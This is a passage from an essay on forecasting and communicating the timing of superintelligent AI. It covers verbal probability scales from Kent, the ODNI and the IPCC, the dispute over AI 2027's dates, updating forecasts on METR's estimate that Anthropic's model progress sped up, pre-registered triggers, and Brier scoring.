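Ord warns officials not to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date they like. A mayor who reasoned this way might ignore a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year because experts also find it credible that it won't. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because that probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but the bluntest responses.

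He wants governments to hedge by preparing for early arrival more than its probability alone would warrant, because the world will be least ready then. He is less sure that people already working on AI risk need this advice, because they may be betting on early dates rather than just hedging against them. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the president will be someone nobody can identify yet, the leading companies may be different, and China may be making its own advanced chips. Plans closely fitted to today's politics may be useless by then, but slow work, such as founding a research field or training students, would have had time to produce results.

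Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years from first plans to real influence. A one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first reduces the book's expected value to 80% of what it would otherwise be, so the book is worth writing if it would otherwise do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. In general, a project that is worthless after ASI has to be 1/(1 − *p*) times as good as that alternative, where *p* is the chance that ASI arrives before the project pays off. The colleague puts that chance at 33% over five years, so the project would have to be 1.5 times as good. Someone who took the AI Futures Project's forecast to imply an 80% chance by the end of 2031, and expected no slowdown, would need a project five times as good.

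Ord adds that work on AI risk is more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick projects and can matter more than the date. His forecast and the colleague's would still lead to the same choice in most cases, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Moving from 33% to 80% would change many more decisions, so the colleague would gain more from finding out whether the early forecasters are right than from deciding between 33% and 20%.

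## Wording a low-confidence forecast

If the colleague told people that ASI by the end of 2031 was "a serious possibility", they would probably all think they understood her, but few would guess that she meant 40%. American intelligence officers discovered this problem in 1951.

### Words with agreed meanings

In March 1951, an official US estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had been thinking of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his staff had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to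 80%. They had argued over the text and approved it without noticing that they disagreed about what the phrase meant.

Kent and a colleague tried to fix this with a chart. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than intelligence evidence could support. So they started again from the odds and settled on five bands. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility". Kent points out that it is possible for any horse in a ten-horse race to win, even one with almost no chance.

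Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent admitted they were right about the readers and gave up on printing the chart in every estimate.

US agencies now have a similar scheme. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to choose from seven bands when they put a likelihood into words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also has seven, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) define in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

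| Kent | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
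| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The colleague's 40% is "unlikely" by the intelligence standard and "about as likely as not" by the IPCC's. On Kent's chart it falls on the line between "probably not" and "chances about even". A reader would need to know which system she was using to understand what she means by any of these phrases.

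Kent also noticed that readers may stop worrying about a grave event if a forecast calls it "improbable", even though a 30% chance of it matters a great deal. He had no single word for this and recommended using a few more words.

### Likelihood and confidence

The intelligence standard distinguishes likelihood, the chance that an event will happen, from confidence, which describes how good the analyst's evidence and reasoning are. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers can confuse them. Given "ASI by 2031 is unlikely, with low confidence", one reader will think that the low confidence makes ASI even less likely, and another that it weakens the word "unlikely". Two sentences avoid this ambiguity: "ASI will probably not arrive by the end of 2031. I have low confidence in that judgement because the evidence is thin."

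Likelihood and confidence constrain each other, because poor evidence can support a probability of 40% but not normally one of 97%. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst who thinks that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and has moderate confidence in that judgement, which makes sense. It wouldn't make sense for the analyst to think that Sylvania will almost certainly invade but have low confidence in that judgement.

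Intelligence agencies don't always keep probability and confidence apart. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The assessment included a scale of fourteen probability terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Most readers probably took these as a higher and a lower probability.

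The IPCC has a separate confidence scale with five levels, from "very low" to "very high". The level depends on how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to report just that, so a strict reading would probably rule out publishing the colleague's 40%. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know".

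This caution suits a body whose numbers governments treat as settled science. Even so, *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of recent IPCC reports, mentions criticism that authors applied the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales were unclear. The colleague's friend may be deciding whether to start a long degree, so he needs odds. "Limited evidence, low agreement" could describe a 5% chance or a 50% one, so the colleague should give him the number first and then describe the evidence.

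### What readers hear

For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they attached to 41 expressions. He counted a meaning as agreed if at least 70% of answers fell within ten percentage points of the most common one. "Likely" passed, with 83% of analysts that close to the most common answer of 70%. "Serious possibility" failed, because only 49% of analysts were that close, and the main spread of answers ran from 25% to 95%. "Could", "might" and "possibly" also failed.

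Wark also asked about "the next few years", a common phrase in AI forecasts. Some respondents thought it meant two to three years, others two to four, and the largest group two to five.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested 223 volunteers from a university community on 13 sentences containing probability words, based on the IPCC's 2007 report. The volunteers estimated the probability each word was meant to convey. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each word.

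The IPCC uses "very likely" for chances above 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers put it below 70%. Being able to open the table helped only a little. Among volunteers who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely", though double negatives in some of the sentences may have confused people. Putting numbers in the sentences clearly helped. The medians were then 17% for "very unlikely" and 24% for "unlikely", and the share of answers outside the IPCC's bands fell from 53% to 41%, which is still high given that the sentences included the ranges.

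*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study of almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and adding numbers helped. Budescu recommends using both words and numbers, since most people prefer words but some prefer numbers. The colleague's forecast is already near the middle, so this tendency would distort it less than it would a forecast of 5% or 95%.

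### Whether a number is too precise

People often avoid numbers because they think "40%" claims more knowledge than they have. Friedman and colleagues tested this worry on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a band, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and measured how much accuracy fell using the Brier score. This score is based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so a higher score is worse.

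| Forecasts rounded to | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven intelligence bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like low, medium and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands, like "we believe" and "we don't believe" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original errors were small and a few questions raise the averages. Their median loss with three bands was 55%, which is still a lot of information to lose.

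For forecasters in general, though, rounding to the seven intelligence bands loses very little accuracy. The forecasts studied also looked only 76 days ahead on average, and nobody has shown that people can make equally fine distinctions about events five years away. So the colleague needn't worry about whether she means 40% or 42%.

Vaguer wording could badly distort her forecast of 40% without a slowdown and 33% allowing for one. In the intelligence scheme, both figures are "unlikely" and round to 32.5%, so the effect of a slowdown disappears. With three equal bands, 40% rounds to 50% and 33% rounds to 17%, which makes the effect look almost five times as large as it is.

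### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts sometimes hide their uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single estimate, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

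The vague sentence lowered average trust in the number from 4.52 to 3.51. The range lowered it only to 4.31, a difference small enough to be chance, and did not reduce trust in the people who wrote the report. In a second experiment, doubling or halving the width of the range made little difference, and people still trusted the number more with a range than with a vague sentence.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with COVID-19 statistics, which found that giving a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but not in its source. In earlier studies described in the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as the opposite.

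All this evidence concerns facts about the past or present, which readers may expect experts to know. They probably expect a forecast to be uncertain, so a range should surprise them less. But no experiment used a range as wide as the colleague's, which spans decades. The results do suggest that "I'm not sure at all" is a poor way to be modest, because it resembles the vague sentence that reduced trust the most.

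### "Could", "plausible" and "can't rule out"

In February, Sam Altman said that early superintelligence could be a couple of years away. Wark's analysts most often took "could" to mean 50%, but Altman's remark would also be true if he thought the chance was 5%, and it will still be true if nothing resembling superintelligence exists by the end of 2028.

Ord's essay for Forethought quotes Dario Amodei as saying in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He might have meant that the chance was above 50%, or only that no other two-year period was more likely. A month later, in his "country of geniuses" forecast, he said only "possibly by 2026 or 2027". Ord treats this as a clarification, but "possibly" is weaker than "most likely". Amodei may have become less sure, or may have meant the same thing both times.

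Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" is much better because it can turn out to be wrong, but a number would also have settled in advance how wrong. On Kent's chart, the phrase leaves a chance of between 1% and 13% that such AI will not exist by then. If it does not, the sceptic would beat Amodei by a factor of sixteen if "almost certainly" meant 95%, but by anything from six to eighty across Kent's range.

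"Can't rule out" commits the speaker to even less than "could", since it means only that she lacks proof that the event won't happen. She can use the phrase whether she thinks ASI by 2028 has a 1% chance or a 60% chance. "Plausible" adds only that she finds the scenario believable.

When the AI Futures Project reconstructed Kokotajlo's past forecasts, it listed his median for 2013 to 2017 as unknown. From about 2013 he had considered AGI within his lifetime "a plausible possibility", but the group found no number from those years, so his views from that period can't be compared with what happened later.

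A speaker can honestly use words like "could" when they have no odds to give and want people to make contingency plans, which is how Kent wanted "possible" to be used. The colleague does have odds, so if she catches herself saying "could", she can ask herself how surprised she would be if the event hadn't happened by the date, and give that answer instead.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Readers can also misunderstand a forecast that gives precise numbers. The title of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, used Kokotajlo's modal year rather than his median, and Lifland's median for AGI was later still, in 2031. Both medians moved later over the following months. In November Kokotajlo was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and in December the group published a new model of AI progress.

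Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project replied that several of these articles contained substantial errors.

Some of them implied that the authors had been confident about 2027, although *AI 2027* had mentioned its uncertainty several times. Some compared the old modal year with a date from the new model or with Kokotajlo's new median. Others mistook the date on the model's website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view.

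The apparent delay depends heavily on the comparison chosen. The table follows the group's convention of treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode with his mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with his median | Mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2½ years |
| Kokotajlo's mode with his median | Mid-2027 | December 2030 | 3½ years |
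| Kokotajlo's mode with Lifland's median | Mid-2027 | January 2035 | 7½ years |

The newspapers were right that the forecast had moved much later, with Kokotajlo's median shifting by two and a half years in nine months. But comparing a mode with a median made the change look a year larger, and confusing two forecasters could add four more years.

Critics can reply that the title encouraged the mistake. The scenario kept 2027 in its title even after Kokotajlo's median had moved past that year, and most people who heard of it probably never read its caveats. The group conceded part of this, calling the comparison wrong "but tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings. One reader of the correction suggested that the group adopt a standard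 vocabulary like Kent's.

The critics have the stronger argument about the title, though the authors have the stronger one about the size of the delay. Journalists have no excuse for attributing confidence to a text that disclaims it, but nearly everyone will read a year on the cover without odds as a prediction. Ord expects the scenario's reputation to suffer when 2027 comes, because so many outlets reported it as a precise forecast. A forecaster who names a year should state in the same sentence whether it is her median or her most likely year, and how likely she thinks superintelligence is to arrive by then.

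### A form for the whole forecast

The colleague needs a new curve to go with her 40%, and she keeps her 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. A lognormal curve through those two points has its median in June 2034 and reaches 90% in 2082. Her earlier curve with a 10% chance of "never" fits the 40% equally well and has almost the same median, but never reaches 90%. She doesn't trust either curve enough to choose between them, and they give similar results for most purposes.

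| Part of the forecast | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Event | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Condition | Nobody deliberately slows AI development |
| Chance by a date | 40% by the end of 2031 |
| Median | 2034 |
| 80% interval | About the start of 2028 to the 2080s, or never |
| Much later or never | About 25% for "after 2050 or never" |
| Basis | Her own judgement, METR's trend and three outside forecasts; much of the evidence for early dates comes from one company |
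| What would change it | Earlier: a second company shows the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. Later: AI remains unreliable at half-hour jobs inside AI companies |

She adds that her chance by the end of 2031 is 33% if she allows for a slowdown. The last two rows follow the intelligence standard, under which analysts should explain the sources of their uncertainty and name signs that would change their judgement. These rows also make "low confidence" more informative, because a reader can see what the forecast depends on and what would overturn it.

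Few people want to hear all of this. Her original sentence was "Maybe around 2028, but I'm not sure at all", and she can now replace it with something short that suits the listener. To her friend she might say:

> I think there's about a one-in-three chance of superintelligent AI by the end of 2031. It probably won't arrive by then, but I'd keep the possibility in mind when choosing a degree. I could easily change my mind.

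This leaves out the definition, the condition and the long tail. Her friend might imagine a much weaker kind of AI, and he can't tell that the number already includes a slowdown. But he can ask, and she can easily fill in what's missing.

A journalist may print only half a sentence, and readers of the article can't ask her anything. She needs a statement that survives cutting:

> I put the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031 at 33%, which means a 67% chance that it comes later or never.

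Giving both sides of the probability follows the advice of Mastrandrea and colleagues, who warn that people react differently to a 10% chance of dying and a 90% chance of surviving. She leaves out her median and her 40% because a second date or percentage could lead someone to compare the wrong two numbers next year. The drawback is that readers learn nothing about how early ASI might come or how weak the evidence is. The journalist may also find the sentence too dull to print.

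A minister has to decide what to prepare for, and can influence whether a slowdown happens. For her the condition matters more than it does for anyone else:

> If no government or company deliberately slows AI development, there is about a 40% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2031, and about a 10% chance by early 2028. Allowing for a possible slowdown, the chance by the end of 2031 is about 33%. The evidence is limited and experts disagree widely, so these figures could change substantially within months.

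The colleague gives the likelihoods first and the state of the evidence in a separate sentence, but drops the one-in-four chance that ASI comes after 2050 or never. That chance matters to a minister planning a university department or a power station. The last sentence is risky because an official who would rather wait may take "could change within months" as permission to wait. Leaving it out would be worse, because the minister would then think the forecast is more certain than it is.

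## Revising the forecast as evidence arrives

The colleague has warned the minister that her figures could change within months. Even without news, they will change a little, because each year that ends without ASI rules out some of the dates she had thought possible.

### A year in which nothing happens

Her first curve gave ASI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. If 2027 passes without it, she removes that 10% and scales up the rest. Her chance of arrival by the end of 2031 falls from 45% to 39% (35 out of 90). Her new median is early 2034, when the old curve reached 55%, the lost 10% plus half of the remaining 90%.

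She can do the same for later years before any of them has begun:

| No ASI by the end of | Chance by the end of 2031 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 45% | End of 2032 |
| 2027 | 39% | Early 2034 |
| 2028 | 30% | Autumn 2035 |
| 2029 | 20% | Mid-2037 |
| 2030 | 10% | Early 2039 |

Every row comes from the curve she drew in December 2026, and she hasn't changed her mind about anything. She should still publish the table along with the forecast, because somebody who saw only the last column might accuse her of postponing the date every time it got close. Her current forecast moves in the same way. After a quiet 2027, the 40% becomes 33% and the median moves from June 2034 to January 2036.

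Most years will bring some evidence besides whether ASI arrived. Suppose 2027 ends without ASI, but one company has an Automated Coder (AC), which she thinks is twice as likely if ASI will arrive by the end of 2031 as if it won't. The year without ASI lowers her probability of ASI by that date from 45% to 39%, and doubling the odds then raises it to 56%. She would end the year expecting ASI sooner than she did at the start, even though it didn't arrive in 2027.

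### Which revisions should be predictable

At the start of 2027, the colleague's first curve implies a 10% chance that ASI will arrive that year, which would raise her forecast to 100%, and a 90% chance that it won't, which would lower her forecast to 39%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 45%, the same as her starting forecast. The weighted average has to equal the starting forecast for any evidence she might receive.

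The rule applies to the average revision, so she can still predict the direction of a particular one. She is 90% sure that her forecast will be lower once 2027 has passed. A small fall in nine cases out of ten balances a large rise in the tenth.

This makes a long run of revisions in one direction hard to interpret. Eli Lifland's median for AGI, as published by the AI Futures Project with those of its other members, was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. If earlier and later moves had been equally likely each time, all five would have gone the same way with a chance of one in sixteen. Each year without AGI should also have pushed his dates slightly later, so a run of moves to earlier dates is more suspicious than a run to later ones. He probably moved too little each time. In 2021 he was discounting early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety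 were biased towards them, and a year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. However, five real surprises could also have produced this record.

A forecaster can also move too much. If a probability is well calibrated, the squares of its changes add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known, where *p* is the starting probability. For the colleague's 40%, that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is the total for six changes of twenty points. If she moved that far at every quarterly review, she would reach this total in eighteen months, and she should suspect that she was reacting to noise.

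### One team's dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later since it published *AI 2027*. It has forecast different milestones at different times, so the table shows the direction of change better than the size.

| Date | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 | Two versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model, with allowance for its errors in Lifland's case |
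| July 2025 | AGI: Lifland 2033 | Corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | AGI: Kokotajlo end of 2029 | A conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI: Kokotajlo about 2030, Lifland 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | AGI: Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 | Little change |
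| April 2026 | AC: Kokotajlo from late 2029 to mid-2028, Lifland by a similar amount | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | New methods based on uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Some of these reasons have nothing to do with AI's progress. In July 2025, for example, Lifland revised his forecast partly to correct mistakes in his own model.

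The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives its reasons in enough detail to check them. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four. The 46 months from January 2026 to late 2029 contain 8.4 doublings at the old rate. At the new rate, those doublings take about 33 months, so the AC arrives a year earlier. He also lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need, which brought the date forward another six months. On a steady trend, the two changes account for the whole revision. About a third of it reflects a new opinion about how good an AC has to be, although an impressive model prompted that opinion.

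Two months earlier, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the team had judged that progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace in its scenario. That judgment covered 2025, while the team based its April revision on the latest pace. A forecast can reasonably move earlier even when progress is behind the scenario, if progress has recently sped up.

### METR's report on Anthropic

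On 5 November 2026, METR published the report that moved so many forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had held around fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

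The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Mowshowitz quotes METR as finding no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following twelve months, but METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the visit, and it wasn't confident in the latest one.

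Anthropic's staff reported far larger effects. In interviews and informal Slack polls, they estimated that the best internal model raised their productivity to about twelve times its normal level on average, according to the Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already recommended in May that Anthropic use larger samples and different framing in its staff surveys.

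The benchmark measurement is firmer, but it also depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic had understated its earlier results, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If Anthropic did understate its earlier results, part of the acceleration is not real. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could be too low if further automation is already speeding up research more than the index shows.

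Readers can't settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, in METR's words, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its main conclusions freely. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

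### From a speed-up to a date

To use METR's finding in their model, Lifland and colleagues had to isolate the part of the acceleration that came from AI. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI's help alone gives a pace of 1.7. They point out that this is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips.

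Because even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given such a pace less than a 4% chance, the group tried several simple methods alongside it:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
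| Keep only model runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | Median February 2027 |

The last method is brute-force Bayesian updating. It runs the model many times with different settings and keeps only the runs whose speed-up for November 2026 matches the 1.7. Of 10,000 runs on Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 would have reached that speed-up. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because most of the runs that matched the 1.7 had accelerated more sharply over the summer than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7.

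A strict filter treats 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly, and throws out all the slower runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the model had given a 30% chance to a speed-up near 1.3 and a 4% chance to one near 1.7, and that METR's finding is three times as likely if the true speed-up is 1.7 than if it is 1.3. The weights are then 0.30 for the slower runs and 0.12 for the faster ones, so the slower runs have 71% of the combined weight. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, so the forecast should keep some of the slower runs.

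In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a typical human researcher's in September 2026. The AI agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test, whose papers reviewers rejected, fell short of that, though Anthropic's internal models may be considerably better than the model those agents ran on. If half the surviving runs have an SAR by February 2027, a lack of any sign of one by March would already count heavily against this version of the model.

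The forecasters combined the methods with their own judgement, and all of them concluded that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 make sense only if TED-AI would follow an SAR quickly. For example, a forecaster who gives an SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance is implying that, if the SAR arrives that year, TED-AI has about a five in seven chance of following before the year ends. METR's report provides little evidence about that step, because METR measured a company in which people still led the research.

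### Reactions to the report

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but not with their size, and kept his probability of an SAR in 2027 below 50%. He noted that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates. The group's own figures support this. If the excess speed due to AI rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it was doubling every 3.3 months, and another year of the same growth would bring progress to almost ten times its normal speed. If the November figure was really 0.4, the excess was doubling every six months, and progress a year later would be only 2.6 times its normal speed.

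His other complaint was that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier. A good deal of evidence was already available. Epoch AI had reported an acceleration in April. In July, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, inferred that coding agents had at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The inference was based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and it requires the new code to be as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with it. Mowshowitz adds that the documentation for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7. Yet METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

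Whether Mowshowitz is right depends on what a person already believed. Someone who accepted the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation learned little from a 1.9 and had no good reason to bring her dates forward by a year. Someone who distrusted Anthropic's figure because the company was preparing to sell shares learned more, since an outside group had looked at the internal data and agreed. Including Anthropic's unreleased models also mattered, because with public models alone, Mowshowitz concedes, one could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

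Other readers doubted that anyone should revise a forecast much on evidence they couldn't see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

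The gap shows how much a literally true summary can obscure. It also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating to impress investors, since the public wording was the more modest of the two.

Doubts about a method should shrink an update, but they rarely justify ignoring the evidence. Suppose a reader gave ASI a 30% chance by the end of 2031 before the report came out. If METR's method is sound, she thinks an estimate near two is 60% likely in a world where ASI arrives by then and 20% likely in a world where it doesn't. If the method is unsound, she thinks the estimate is 40% likely in both. If she trusted the method completely, she would update to 56%. If she gives it only a 60% chance of being sound, the estimate is 52% likely in the first world and 28% likely in the second, so she updates to 44%. She would stay at 30% only if she thought the estimate was equally likely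 in both worlds.

### Naming the triggers in advance

A forecaster can easily decide after seeing a result that she had expected it. She can guard against this by writing down beforehand which results would change her forecast and by how much.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a trigger for revising a forecast. Its author would "radically shorten" his timelines if the productivity gain were real. Anthropic's staff had reported a gain of that size in a survey, but the author wanted to know what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. The trigger is hard to apply because it depends on the gain being real, not just reported. By October the staff were reporting a gain three times as large, and outsiders still couldn't tell whether the original one was real.

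*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by Todd, uses revenue, which is easier to observe. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- or fourfold, so the total could speed up just because Anthropic's share of it was rising. Todd therefore proposed checking Anthropic's growth once it made up most of the total. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year, the industry would have accelerated, and if it slowed to OpenAI's rate, the old trend would have continued. This works well as a trigger because Todd said what each outcome would mean before he knew the result.

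The AI Futures Project invited its readers in January to predict the year's benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. The colleague can turn predictions like these into triggers by giving each result two probabilities, one for a world in which ASI arrives by the end of 2031 and one for a world in which it doesn't. Starting from her 40%, she writes down three results that she might see by the end of June 2027:

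| Result | Chance if ASI arrives by the end of 2031 | Chance if it doesn't | Her forecast if it happens | Her forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator finds a speed-up of at least 1.5 at a second company | 60% | 30% | 57% | 28% |
| OpenAI's agents succeed at 70% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours (46% in October) | 60% | 35% | 53% | 29% |
| METR finds that time horizons now take more than six months to double | 10% | 35% | 16% | 48% |

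For the first row, the overall chance of the result is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30%, or 42%. Of those 42 points, 24 come from the world with ASI, so seeing the result raises her forecast to 24/42, or 57%. If the result doesn't appear, 16 of the remaining 58 points come from that world, so her forecast falls to 28%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by 42 and 58, is her original 40%. Any other average would mean she had made a mistake, most often by raising her forecast for good news without lowering it when the news doesn't come.

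The last column shows that she also has to revise her forecast when no new evidence appears. Six months without a second company showing a speed-up would lower her estimate by twelve points, which is easy to overlook because no headline reports it. But an evaluator who looks and finds no speed-up gives her much more evidence than a company that lets nobody look. She therefore limits the row to cases where somebody has been allowed to check.

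The results in these rows are also correlated. If she saw the first two and treated them as independent, she would go to 70%. But once a second company has shown a speed-up, better agents at OpenAI are less surprising whether or not ASI arrives by the end of 2031. If she then thinks the second result is 75% likely with ASI by that date and 60% likely without it, she would go only to 63% after seeing both.

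An earlier test may come from Anthropic, which McCandlish said in November would publish its own analysis of its progress within weeks. The colleague expects it to show an acceleration by a factor of about two and decides that such a figure won't change her forecast, because it would come from largely the same data as METR's. If Anthropic reports a figure below 1.4, she will go back to the first row of her table and ask whether even the first company has shown the speed-up she is waiting to see at a second.

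## Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

The colleague can use her triggers to revise her forecast, but not to judge how well she forecasts. For that she needs a scoring rule, which compares a probability with what happened. So far, scoring ASI forecasts can only penalize people who expected ASI by now. The best substitute is to score forecasters' nearer predictions, then judge how relevant those scores are to forecasting superintelligence.

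### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If ASI arrives by the end of 2031, a 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and a 40% forecast scores 0.36, which is worse. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.16.

Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. A person who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* should expect a score of

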